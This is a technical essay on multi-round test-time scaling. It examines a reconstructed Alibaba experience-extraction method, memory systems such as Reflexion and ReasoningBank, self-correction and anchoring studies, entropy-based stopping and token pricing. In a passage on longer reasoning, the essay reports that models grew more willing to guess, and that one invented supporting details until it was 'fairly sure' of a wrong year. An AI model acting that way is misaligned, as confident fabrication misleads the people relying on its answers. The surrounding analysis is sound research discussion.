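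### One problem through two rounds

Consider a small invented example: for how many whole numbers n from 1 to 100 is n² + n divisible by 6?

Suppose round one produces three attempts, with the answers 67, 66 and 33. The first two factor the expression into n(n + 1). One of two consecutive numbers is always even, so only divisibility by 3 remains to be checked. The product is divisible by 3 when n leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 3. Both attempts count 33 multiples of 3, but the first counts 34 numbers with remainder 2 and the second counts 33. The third attempt counts only the multiples of 3 and misses the cases in which n + 1 is a multiple of 3.

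A vote would be a three-way tie. The extraction step could instead produce this record:

- Settled: n(n + 1) is always even.
- Settled: n must leave remainder 0 or 2 on division by 3. (Counting only multiples of 3 is wrong, because n = 2 gives 6.)
- Settled: 33 of the numbers are multiples of 3.
- Open: do 33 or 34 of the numbers leave remainder 2?

Round two only has to settle the count. The numbers in question are 2, 5, 8, …, 98, and there are (98 − 2)/3 + 1 = 33 of them. The total is 33 + 33 = 66. (From 1 to 100, 34 numbers leave remainder 1, which may be where the wrong count came from.)

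The record reduces three conflicting answers to one narrow question. A second round is unnecessary on a problem this small, because a model that can compare the three attempts and find where they disagree can also count to 33 in the same pass, as the synthesis methods in the previous section do. Another round is worthwhile when answering the question takes more work than the extraction step can do, such as proving a lemma or searching through many cases, because several new attempts can then focus on that question.

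### When a settled finding is false

Now suppose that two of the three attempts make the mistake of counting only multiples of 3. One of them counts correctly and answers 33, the other miscounts and answers 34, and the remaining attempt gives the right answer, 66. An extraction step that follows the majority could write:

- Settled: n must be a multiple of 3.
- Open: are there 33 or 34 multiples of 3 up to 100?

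Round two works as intended, and every attempt counts 33 multiples and answers 33. The attempts now all agree on a wrong answer, although the three different answers from round one included the correct one.

If the extraction step had listed the same claim as open, one of the new attempts would probably have tried n = 2 and refuted it in a line. Listing a false claim as settled is therefore a much worse error than listing a true one as open, since it can keep later rounds from reaching the correct answer, while the other error only makes the next round use extra tokens to derive the finding again.

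The risk grows with the number of findings an answer depends on. If it depends on five, and each independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all five will be correct only 77% of the time. A round that checks none of them cannot be right more often than that, unless errors happen to cancel out.

Bai and colleagues' paper contains a real case, although they present it as a success. The problem, from AIME 2024, is to find the smallest base b in which more than ten two-digit numbers have digits that add up to the number's square root. For example, 81 is written as 63 in base 13, and 6 + 3 = 9. If k is the sum of the digits, k(k − 1) must be a multiple of b − 1.

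The paper gives one extracted rule from each of three rounds. The first two contain this condition and are correct. The third adds that k must therefore leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by b − 1. Bai and colleagues call this rule "the most strategic" of the three because it leaves so few candidates to check.

The rule is false, and the example in the problem statement refutes it. There, k is 9 and b − 1 is 12, so k(k − 1) = 72 is a multiple of 12, but 9 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 12. The rule works when b − 1 is a prime or a power of a prime, and the solution depends on bases where it is neither. Each record in the series is tidier and more specific than the one before, but the final one rules out the correct answer, 211. A solver that trusted the rule would find at most one such number in every base and conclude that no base has more than ten.

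One case cannot establish how often this happens, and a model with the rule in its prompt might notice the contradiction. But the case shows that a record can seem increasingly useful while becoming less accurate.

Designers have tried to limit the damage through prompts. Zhuang and colleagues tell the model to take the earlier findings "with a grain of salt" and to explain any disagreement with the previous solution. *RSIAgent* (2026), a system that writes down lessons as it explores new software environments, has an instruction to preserve uncertainty where evidence is incomplete and never to record a failed attempt as a verified success. Another possible safeguard is to run one attempt in each round without the record, so at least one answer does not depend on it.

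Each of these precautions gives up some of the saving. Including a quick test with each finding would give up less, because checking a claim is often much less work than deriving it. In the example, testing n = 2 is enough to expose the false premise. Alibaba mentions no such check. The concern is practical, since *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* found that 53.8% of multi-round runs had become stuck in a narrow set of answers within four states.

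### Trajectories, answers, summaries and weights

In the example, passing all three raw trajectories to round two instead of the extracted experience would lose nothing, and the model could spot an error that the extraction step had missed. But the model would also have to work out for itself where the trajectories disagree, and longer trajectories would soon fill the context window.

At the other extreme, the bare answers 67, 66 and 33 take up almost no space, but they show only that the attempts disagree, not where. Answers can still be useful in a record. On AIME, for example, Zhuang and colleagues list the answers that the model has already rejected.

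A general summary describes what happened in earlier attempts, while extracted experience consists of what the next attempt needs. For example, "Three attempts factored the expression, considered divisibility by 2 and 3, and reached different totals" is an accurate summary, but it contains nothing useful for round two. The distinction isn't strict, since a model can be prompted to include what the next attempt needs in a summary. Madaan and colleagues call their record a summary, and it includes contradictions and open subgoals.

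Experience is also separate from the model's Memory tool, which concerns the user. In the reconstructed procedure, the system would start each query with an empty record, even if another person had asked the same question a minute earlier.

As in all test-time scaling, the model's weights stay the same. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, also build lessons into the weights. During training, they have a model solve problems with the help of experience, rewrite the solutions to remove all trace of the experience, and train on the rewritten versions. The model can then apply the lesson to any question without a record of the experience.

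### Memory that carries over to other questions

Many systems keep written lessons, and most do so to help with later tasks. Three influential examples are *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) and *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

| System | What it stores | When it reuses it | What judges the attempts |
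|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's method (reconstructed) | Findings about one question | Next round on the same question | Probably the model |
| Reflexion | Usually one to three reflections on failed attempts | Next attempt at the same task | Answer key, fixed rules, tests or a model |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies, solution sketches and code | Later questions | The model |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings, each with a title | Later tasks that resemble the original | The model |

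Reflexion is the closest to Alibaba's method because it retries the same task. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again, until an evaluator accepts the result. The main difference is that Alibaba's system gets no signal of whether its answer to a benchmark question is correct. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, Reflexion compares each answer with the answer key between attempts, so it retries only after a wrong answer.

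Shinn and colleagues also ran an early version of a comparison that Alibaba does not report. On 100 HotPotQA questions, they gave the model its most recent trajectory, either alone or with a written reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, which suggests that an explicit lesson helps beyond the raw text. But the model had the trajectory in both cases, so the experiment does not show that a lesson can replace it.

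In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model answers question i with the help of a memory M(i). A curator, usually the same model with another prompt, then produces M(i+1) from the old memory, the question and the answer. This has almost the same form as the reconstructed update of E(r), except that i counts questions and r counts rounds on one question. What is worth storing therefore differs: "33 numbers leave remainder 2" is vital for the next round of the example but useless for the next question, where a general method such as "Factor the expression before testing divisibility" is vital, though it is useless for the next round.

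Suzgun and colleagues obtained their most dramatic result on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with better instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with the memory. Early on, it found a short Python program that tries every combination, which it then reused. The gain depends on seeing the same kind of puzzle a hundred times. Experience about a single question cannot produce such a gain, so these results are poor evidence for Alibaba's method.

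ReasoningBank serves agents that browse websites or repair software. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system stores lessons from both successes and failures, then retrieves the most similar entries for each new task. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on one set of shopping tasks, but the agents performed about equally well when its accuracy was simulated at levels between 70% and 90%. This tolerance for errors probably does not extend to Alibaba's method, because a false finding in a question's record reaches every attempt in the next round, whereas a bad entry in a large bank affects only the tasks that retrieve it.

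In one variant of Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank, the system makes five attempts at each task and compares them before writing lessons. On the shopping tasks, the best of five attempts succeeded 55.1% of the time, against 52.4% when the system extracted lessons from each attempt separately. Comparing the attempts seems to produce better lessons, which favours an extraction step that reads all N trajectories together.

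Work in 2026 has concentrated on choosing and checking lessons. *KACE* (2026) stores mathematics lessons on cards and selects them by subject and difficulty. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) groups similar lessons into clusters that can serve several subjects. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a model that took no part in the attempts proposes lessons, and the system stores only those that both participating models approve. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) uses randomised experiments to curate lessons. The approval step could also work for a record kept for a single question, but randomised experiments would be difficult because four attempts per round are far too few to measure whether an entry helps.

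Some systems combine both kinds of record. *SheetCompass* (2026), which works on spreadsheets, logs the current task, including error messages and failed checks. When the task ends, it saves the most useful lessons to a permanent store.

Alibaba's method probably doesn't carry experience from one question to the next, since the team presents its rounds as an alternative to raising N, the number of parallel samples, on a single question. If it did, its benchmark scores would depend on the order of the questions, and the comparison with parallel sampling would no longer be like for like.

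## When self-reflection corrects errors and when it keeps them

Between rounds, Alibaba's system learns only from its own trajectories. Researchers call this kind of reflection intrinsic self-correction, meaning that a model re-examines its own answer without an answer key, tool or person to judge it. Whether this improves the answer depends heavily on the question.

### What a second look can add

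Reflection cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this as an inequality. Let A be the correct answer to question c, M the trained model, T everything it writes across all attempts, and Â the answer it returns. Then

I(A; Â | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c),

where I(X; Y | c) is the information that Y carries about X, given the question. If the training data never included a person's birthday, no number of rounds will recover it.

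On many other questions, the model has the knowledge it needs, but the answer takes long reasoning, and a mistake at any step can make it wrong. A fresh derivation may avoid the mistake, but an ordinary parallel attempt is just as likely to. Comparing attempts helps more than sampling alone because the model can look for the mistake where they disagree. Checking an answer also sometimes takes much less work than finding it.

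In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction on SAT problems, an extreme case of answers that are easy to check. These problems ask for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Finding one can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. When the researchers told each of five models to revisit its answer once, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

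Self-reflection helped little on questions that required expert knowledge. On 161 multiple-choice questions from HLE, one of the tests Alibaba used, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model changed 17 wrong answers to right and 15 right answers to wrong. It lost more than a quarter of its initially right answers, probably because many of them were lucky guesses.

### Why strong models gain little

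Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the balance between repairs and damage. Let a be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ah.

A strong model has few wrong answers to repair and many correct ones to lose. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, first solved 1,220 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and spoiled 31 of the correct ones (2.5%). The repair rate was more than ten times the damage rate, and the model still ended up four answers worse off. (About half of its first attempts ran into a token limit, so it might do better with more room.)

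At 87.4%, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's ordinary score on GPQA, the repair rate would have to be about seven times the damage rate just to break even.

The wording of the request matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising their answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral instruction, while instructions that pushed the models harder to change their answers turned more right answers wrong than they corrected.

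### The 2023 finding and what has changed

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options often look plausible.

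Several earlier papers had reported large gains from self-reflection. Huang and colleagues found that some of these, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, came from using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4's GSM8K score rose to 97.5% with the key, but users don't have one. Other gains came from revision requests that made up for a poor first prompt.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether debate beats a simple vote over the same number of responses, as any multi-round method has to. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

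The 2023 conclusion about self-correction no longer holds in general. In Stav and colleagues' pooled results for five models, revision improved performance on every benchmark. Zhang's tests of 29 open models had more mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some of the gains Zhang found may reflect weak first attempts. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but it normally scores above 80%, so something probably went wrong in its first attempt.

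Reasoning models already reflect within a single trajectory. They reach an answer, write something like "wait", and check it before they finish. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this reflection in 3,427 trajectories from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, locating every point where the model had arrived at a candidate answer. More than 90% of the reflections between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. Most of those answers may well have been right, so this figure alone doesn't show that the reflection was wasted. But everything after the first candidate took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although hard problems should need it more.

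Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report more pessimistic results in *FoE*. They compared the first solution in a trajectory with the later ones, excluding cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, the later solutions corrected an error in 7.1% of the remaining cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 13.0%. Kang and colleagues' figures, which show a small net gain, are easier to interpret because they include the cases where everything was right. Both groups found that corrections were rare.

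Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts that pointed out an early mistake. During its first solution, Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67% of the time. During later solutions it did so less than 5% of the time, and usually changed the wording while keeping the faulty logic. This is a point in favour of Alibaba's design, which starts new trajectories instead of extending old ones, though how fresh they are depends on what the record contains.

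### Think Twice: passing on only the answer

*Think Twice* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the smallest possible record of each round, the final answer. It discards the reasoning, adds the answer to the original question, and tells the model to "please re-answer". Each round has only one trajectory, so the model has nothing to compare and no findings to build on. Removing the old reasoning is meant to keep the model from repeating the same mistake.

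They ran four rounds with QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team:

| Round | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | 97.2 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 76.6 | 10,097 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 97.8 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 78.0 | 7,348 |
| 3 | 82.8 | 97.8 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 78.3 | 6,825 |
| 4 | 83.1 | 97.7 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 6,550 |

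Two thirds of the total gain came in round two, and the next two rounds added 0.3 and 0.4 points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that the model had nearly mastered, scores did not improve after round two. Four other models, including DeepSeek-R1, gained between 1.0 and 1.8 points on average from a second round.

These gains are small but consistent, unlike the results from 2023. *Think Twice* provides good evidence that a second round beats stopping after the first. It does not show that a second round beats parallel sampling, because four rounds took about 31,000 tokens per question, enough for three independent first-round attempts, and Tian and colleagues do not report how a vote over three such attempts would have scored.

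Alibaba claims that later rounds skip settled work. Later trajectories did use about a third fewer tokens, but the prompt contained no intermediate conclusions that would have let the model skip ahead. They may be shorter partly because the model checked its work less. On AIME, it wrote "wait" 68 times per answer in round one and 51 times in round two. Words of hesitation also became rarer on problems it got wrong in both rounds, so the model sounded more confident even though its answers were still wrong.

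A first attempt to train a model for multi-round correction did not help. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 examples, and its round-two average was 73.5, compared with 74.2 without the training.

### How an earlier answer pulls later ones towards it

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value or answer already seen. It matters for any method that uses the results of earlier attempts as input to a new one.

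Showing a model a common wrong answer can reverse the result of a vote, even if few attempts switch to it. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a question are right, 30% give one particular wrong answer, and the rest are spread across other answers. A vote over many attempts returns the correct answer. If every attempt is shown the common wrong answer, and 10% of those that would have given another answer switch to it, the correct answer drops to 36% and the wrong one rises to 37%, so the wrong answer wins. If the prompt had shown the correct answer instead, the same rate of switching would have widened its lead. Shen and Yao (2026) prove a general version of this in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*: showing a candidate answer makes that answer more likely, whether or not it is true.

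A wrong earlier answer can realistically make a model abandon a right one about 10% of the time. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 classified 219 items with and without seeing a wrong label from an earlier judge. Of the 167 items it got right on its own, it switched to the wrong label on 17. The two prompts also differed in other details, so the label may not explain the whole effect. Reasoning step by step did not prevent this, but an explicit warning brought the estimated loss of accuracy to zero, give or take five percentage points.

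Models differ widely in how often they keep their original answer after the correct one has changed. *DERELAB* (2026) measures this rate by changing the facts partway through a conversation. On one type of reasoning, the rate was 43% for GPT-5.1 and 2% for GPT-5-mini. Nobody has published such a figure for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. More thinking does not seem to help, since extra deliberation did not reduce anchoring on numbers in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). Asking models to restate the anchor before answering seemed to help a little, but with only five test items this could be chance.

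Shen and Yao found that a model's errors persist even when it cannot see its earlier answer. They asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then separately for one with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the reasoned answer repeated the same error 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 62% of the time on MuSR, a set of short mysteries and similar puzzles. Wrong answers also tended to match across repeated samples, more so for larger models and reasoning models. A stronger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but checking whether its attempts agree may be less likely to reveal the ones it does make.

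The model was also poor at judging whether it had been right to change its answer. Shen and Yao took questions where Qwen3-8B's answer midway through its reasoning differed from its final answer, and had it choose between the two without labels. It picked the final answer more than 95% of the time. When the midway answer was correct, it chose that answer in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and in none on MuSR. An extraction step that asks the same model which of its findings to trust could easily have the same bias.

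One remedy is to have three other models solve the disputed questions without seeing either answer. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 59.0% to 66.0%. When the models could read one another's answers and revise, the score was 61.3%. Some of the gain must come from the stronger models, but both arrangements used them.

In Alibaba's method, anchoring makes a false "settled" claim in the shared record, like the one in the divisibility example, more dangerous. Madaan and colleagues describe an alternative in which each new attempt receives a different random selection of earlier solutions, so one mistake may not reach all of them. In tests of PaCoRe, a related method, untrained models had the opposite problem and ignored the other attempts.

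### Stopping when the answers agree

If most of the benefit comes in round two, a system needs a way to decide when to stop. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Termination for Multi-round Parallel Reasoning*, use semantic entropy, a measure of how much a set of answers disagrees. They group answers with the same meaning and estimate the probability of each group. In its standard form, semantic entropy is

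SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

summed over the groups C. If all the answers agree, SE is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is log 2, or about 0.69. (Xu and colleagues use an approximation based on the model's token probabilities, which gives much larger numbers.)

Their system, SEAT, generates N attempts per round and shows each new attempt all N answers from the round before. It has two stopping rules. The first stops when entropy falls below a fixed threshold. They measured entropy on a large set of mathematics problems and set the threshold so that a fifth of the cases fell below it. That fifth contained 74% to 78% of all the correct answers. The second rule needs no preset threshold. It stops at the first round with lower entropy than round one. With this rule, more than 70% of runs ended at round two.

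Both rules detect when the attempts have come to agree, not whether another round would be useless. Agreement usually means that the attempts are right, but one of Xu and colleagues' cases is an exception. A 7-billion-parameter model answered the same question over many rounds, with eight attempts in each. The expected accuracy rose from 12.5% to 37.5%, then fell to zero, while the entropy dropped from 63 to 0.14 by round seven. By then the model was skipping most of its reasoning and repeating one wrong answer. The baseline rule would have stopped at round two, when accuracy was at its highest, but only because the entropy had fallen. A model that agrees on a wrong answer in round two will also satisfy the rule.

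With eight attempts per round, SEAT raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 52.9% to 66.3% when one attempt was picked at random. When the answer was chosen by vote both with and without SEAT, the gain was smaller, from 65.8% to 69.2%, and SEAT used at least twice as many attempts.

The SEAT results also allow a fairer comparison, which the paper does not include. Since most runs stop at round two, SEAT with four attempts per round uses about eight attempts. With a vote at the end, it averaged 74.9% over the five benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a vote over eight attempts in a single round. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SEAT averaged 65.7% and the single round 66.5%. So at roughly equal numbers of attempts, showing the model its earlier answers made almost no difference. SEAT passes on answers without any findings, so a richer record could still do better, but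 the gain would have to come from what the record contains rather than from simply having a second round.

### When longer thinking stops helping

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, without search access, on questions that depend mainly on recalling facts. They varied how long the models reasoned by changing the effort setting or token budget, or by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro became consistently more accurate with longer reasoning, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. The accuracy of o4-mini stayed almost the same when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

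Longer thinking often increased the number of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The models had become more willing to guess. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions that it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one trajectory, the model began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show this harm, because it counts a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

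There is also evidence of diminishing returns in mathematics. Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRetrieve*, used the same trick of adding "Wait". On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B scored 93.3% with about 8,000 tokens of reasoning, 92.1% with 11,700, 94.1% with 15,400 and 93.5% with 21,100. These scores come from a single run on 500 problems, so one percentage point is only five problems and the ups and downs may well be noise. The plateau is more convincing, because the model scored 93.2% even when it stopped by itself after about 5,500 tokens. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 83% to 52% on GSM8K. However, forcing a model to continue after it has finished is cruder than starting a new round, so these results suggest a possible problem with Alibaba's method but don't test it directly.

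### Which questions should gain from more rounds

Self-reflection is most likely to help with questions that the model can sometimes solve and whose answers it can easily check. These include many programming problems, puzzles with explicit constraints, and math problems where the model can substitute the answer back into the problem. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers for each subtask of a reasoning benchmark. The ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain from revision. Long derivations should also benefit if the first round produces a specific disagreement that the model can resolve in the next.

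Self-reflection should help little on questions that test only recall, or on questions where the first attempts already agree, whether those attempts are right or wrong. GPQA and HLE mix recall with reasoning, so gains on them should be modest unless something else supplies the missing facts.

The inequality at the start of this section applies only to systems that consult nothing but the model. Tools can help correct errors because a search result, for example, can add information that the model never had. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its rate of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. A code interpreter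 helps by avoiding the model's arithmetic slips, though it adds no facts about the world.

Worked examples from outside can also help a model that is stuck. Singh and colleagues' system pauses the model's reasoning, retrieves a similar problem with its solution, and inserts both. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B scored 35.6% with this method, compared with 22.2% when it was made to think longer unaided. With random examples it scored only 27.8%, so most of the gain came from the examples' relevance. But when the retrieved problem differed from the real one in a crucial detail, the model could settle confidently on a wrong answer.

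The value of outside evidence depends on how well it fits the question. If a model misreads a programming problem and then writes its own tests, the tests will probably contain the same misreading, and the wrong program will pass. Tests supplied with the problem do not have this weakness. Qwen3-Max-Thinking can search the web and run code, but Alibaba does not say whether the model uses these tools to check findings before they enter the record.

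## Context space, token cost and delay

Alibaba's third premise is that extracted experience uses the context window better than raw trajectories do. The company also says that its method scores higher than parallel sampling at about the same token use. That would give more correct answers for the same spending, but it would not reduce the cost of answering a question. If one attempt takes 30,000 tokens, sixteen attempts take about 480,000, whether they run together or in rounds.

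Alibaba published one pair of scores per benchmark, which is not enough to tell whether its method saves tokens. To show that, it would have to report how many tokens each method needs to reach the same score.

### How trajectories fill the window

Trajectories on hard problems are long. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem on IMO-AnswerBench, and Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 29,615. On GPQA Diamond, the two models wrote 11,000 to 12,000.

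Seven trajectories of 30,000 tokens each take up 210,000 of the 262,144 tokens in Qwen3-Max-Thinking's window. That leaves about 52,000, less than the 81,920 that Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* allows for reasoning. Nine trajectories would not fit. Seven notes of 1,000 tokens each would take up less than 3% of the window, so Alibaba's premise is plainly true as far as space goes. Qwen4-Max's million-token window would hold sixteen raw trajectories, but the model would still have to process them.

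Reading the trajectories together also takes disproportionate computation. Standard attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another, compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the input length. Reading N trajectories of L tokens all at once takes work proportional to (NL)², compared with N × L² for reading each one separately. With seven trajectories, reading them separately takes a seventh of the work.

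### How well models read long inputs

When Rodionov and colleagues placed long passages of Shakespeare before each IMO-AnswerBench problem, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8% and its reasoning shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell by only 2.5 points. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems.

The models mostly identified the passages as irrelevant and continued with the problem, but they checked their work less. In Qwen3-32B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the reasoning before the first candidate answer became 12% shorter and the reasoning after it 36% shorter. The researchers also cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished solutions and had the model write them again. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens in the prompt, it ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with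 21% without the irrelevant tokens.

Adding just a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. So even a compact record might shorten later attempts by leading the model to check its work less, as may have happened in *Think Twice*.

A long context can lower a model's accuracy even without distracting content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, extended problems to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Padding the problems with blank space instead also lowered accuracy for most models, though a Gemini model improved on GSM8K. These models are now old. Du and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles experience extraction. The model first recites the relevant evidence,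 then solves the problem from that shorter text. This improved GPT-4o's score on a long-context test by up to 4%.

Unlike irrelevant text such as Shakespeare, raw trajectories concern the problem at hand, so a model may gain more from their content than it loses to their length. Tests comparing summaries with longer text have had mixed results. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) includes a control that replaces the summary with a verbatim copy of the latest reasoning at the same token budget. Shortening the context helped on its own, but accuracy also depended on which content was kept, and learned summaries seemed to preserve more of what the model needed to continue.

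*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for compact records. On tasks that combine many data records and then reason about the result, a Qwen model scored 92.0% with precomputed aggregates and 31.0% when it read all the records. Nearly half the tasks counted as failures for full reading because they exceeded the length limit. On the rest, the model scored 96.8% with aggregates and 57.4% with full reading.

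Clinical dialogues gave the opposite result. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), models that read the full text answered 94% to 97% of questions about single facts, while models that read a summary answered 35% to 51%. A summary of a patient's history can easily omit a detail needed to answer a later question. Alibaba's extraction step is easier because the question is available when it runs, but it can still discard a step that would have exposed an error. The most direct test would be to remove the compaction step from a multi-round system, as one experiment with PaCoRe did.

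Qwen3-Max-Thinking reads long documents reasonably well. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts, Alibaba Cloud reports a score of 68.7, compared with 70.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. A shorter input could still help, but this result doesn't suggest that the model would be unable to keep track of seven trajectories.

### A price example

The launch prices of Qwen3-Max-Thinking depend on the length of each request's input, as Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) records. A longer input raises the price of the output too:

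| Input tokens in the request | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $1.20 | $6 |
| 32K to 128K | $2.40 | $12 |
| Above 128K | $3 | $15 |

Suppose the model makes seven attempts at a question, each 30,000 tokens long, and then writes a synthesis of 20,000 tokens. It can read all seven trajectories in one request, or first write a 1,000-token note on each in a separate request and synthesise from the notes:

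| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate seven trajectories | few | 210,000 | $1.26 |
| Synthesise from the raw trajectories | 210,000 | 20,000 | $0.93 |
| Extract seven notes | 210,000 | 7,000 | $0.29 |
| Synthesise from the notes | 7,000 | 20,000 | $0.13 |

The calculation leaves out the question and instructions, which are short, and assumes that the model writes each note without reasoning first. It also assumes that the synthesis is equally long and good either way.

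On top of the cost of the attempts themselves, the notes cost $0.42 and the raw trajectories $0.93. The whole answer therefore costs $1.68 with notes instead of $2.19, a saving of 23%. The saving comes entirely from the price tiers. The notes take more tokens, 244,000 against 230,000, because the model still has to read every trajectory once. If every request were priced at $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the notes would cost $0.42 and the raw trajectories $0.37. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives a single price for Qwen3.8-Max, a later model, of $2 for input and $6 for output. At that price, the notes would again cost slightly more ($0.60 against $0.54).

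Notes save much more money when several attempts read them, as in Alibaba's method. Extraction adds a cost only once, while the text passed on adds a cost for every attempt that reads it in the next round. If four new attempts of 20,000 tokens each follow the first seven, the notes route costs $0.81 and the raw route costs $3.72. Even without price tiers, the raw route would cost $1.49.

Caching narrows the gap. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache*, storing a text costs 125% of the normal input price, and reading it again within five minutes costs 10%, provided the new request begins with exactly the same text. This doesn't help a single synthesis, which reads each trajectory once and would cost $1.09 with the storage charge. If an earlier request had stored all seven trajectories, the synthesis would cost only $0.36, less than with the notes. For the four new attempts, caching cuts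 the cost of using raw trajectories from $3.72 to about $2.24, still well above the $0.81 with notes. That saving requires a short request to fill the cache first, because four attempts that started together would all miss it.

Longer notes reduce the saving. Extraction and a single synthesis cost $0.57 at 4,000 tokens per note and $0.79 at 5,000, because the seven notes then exceed 32K tokens in total and move the synthesis into the next price tier. Reading the raw trajectories is cheaper if the notes are longer than about 7,400 tokens each, or if the model reasons for more than about 12,000 tokens before writing each 1,000-token note.

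Price also conflicts with quality. Separate requests are cheap because each one stays below 32K tokens, but the system then can't compare the attempts within a request to find where they disagree. If all seven trajectories go into one request that produces the same 7,000 tokens of notes, extraction and synthesis together cost $0.86, which removes most of the saving.

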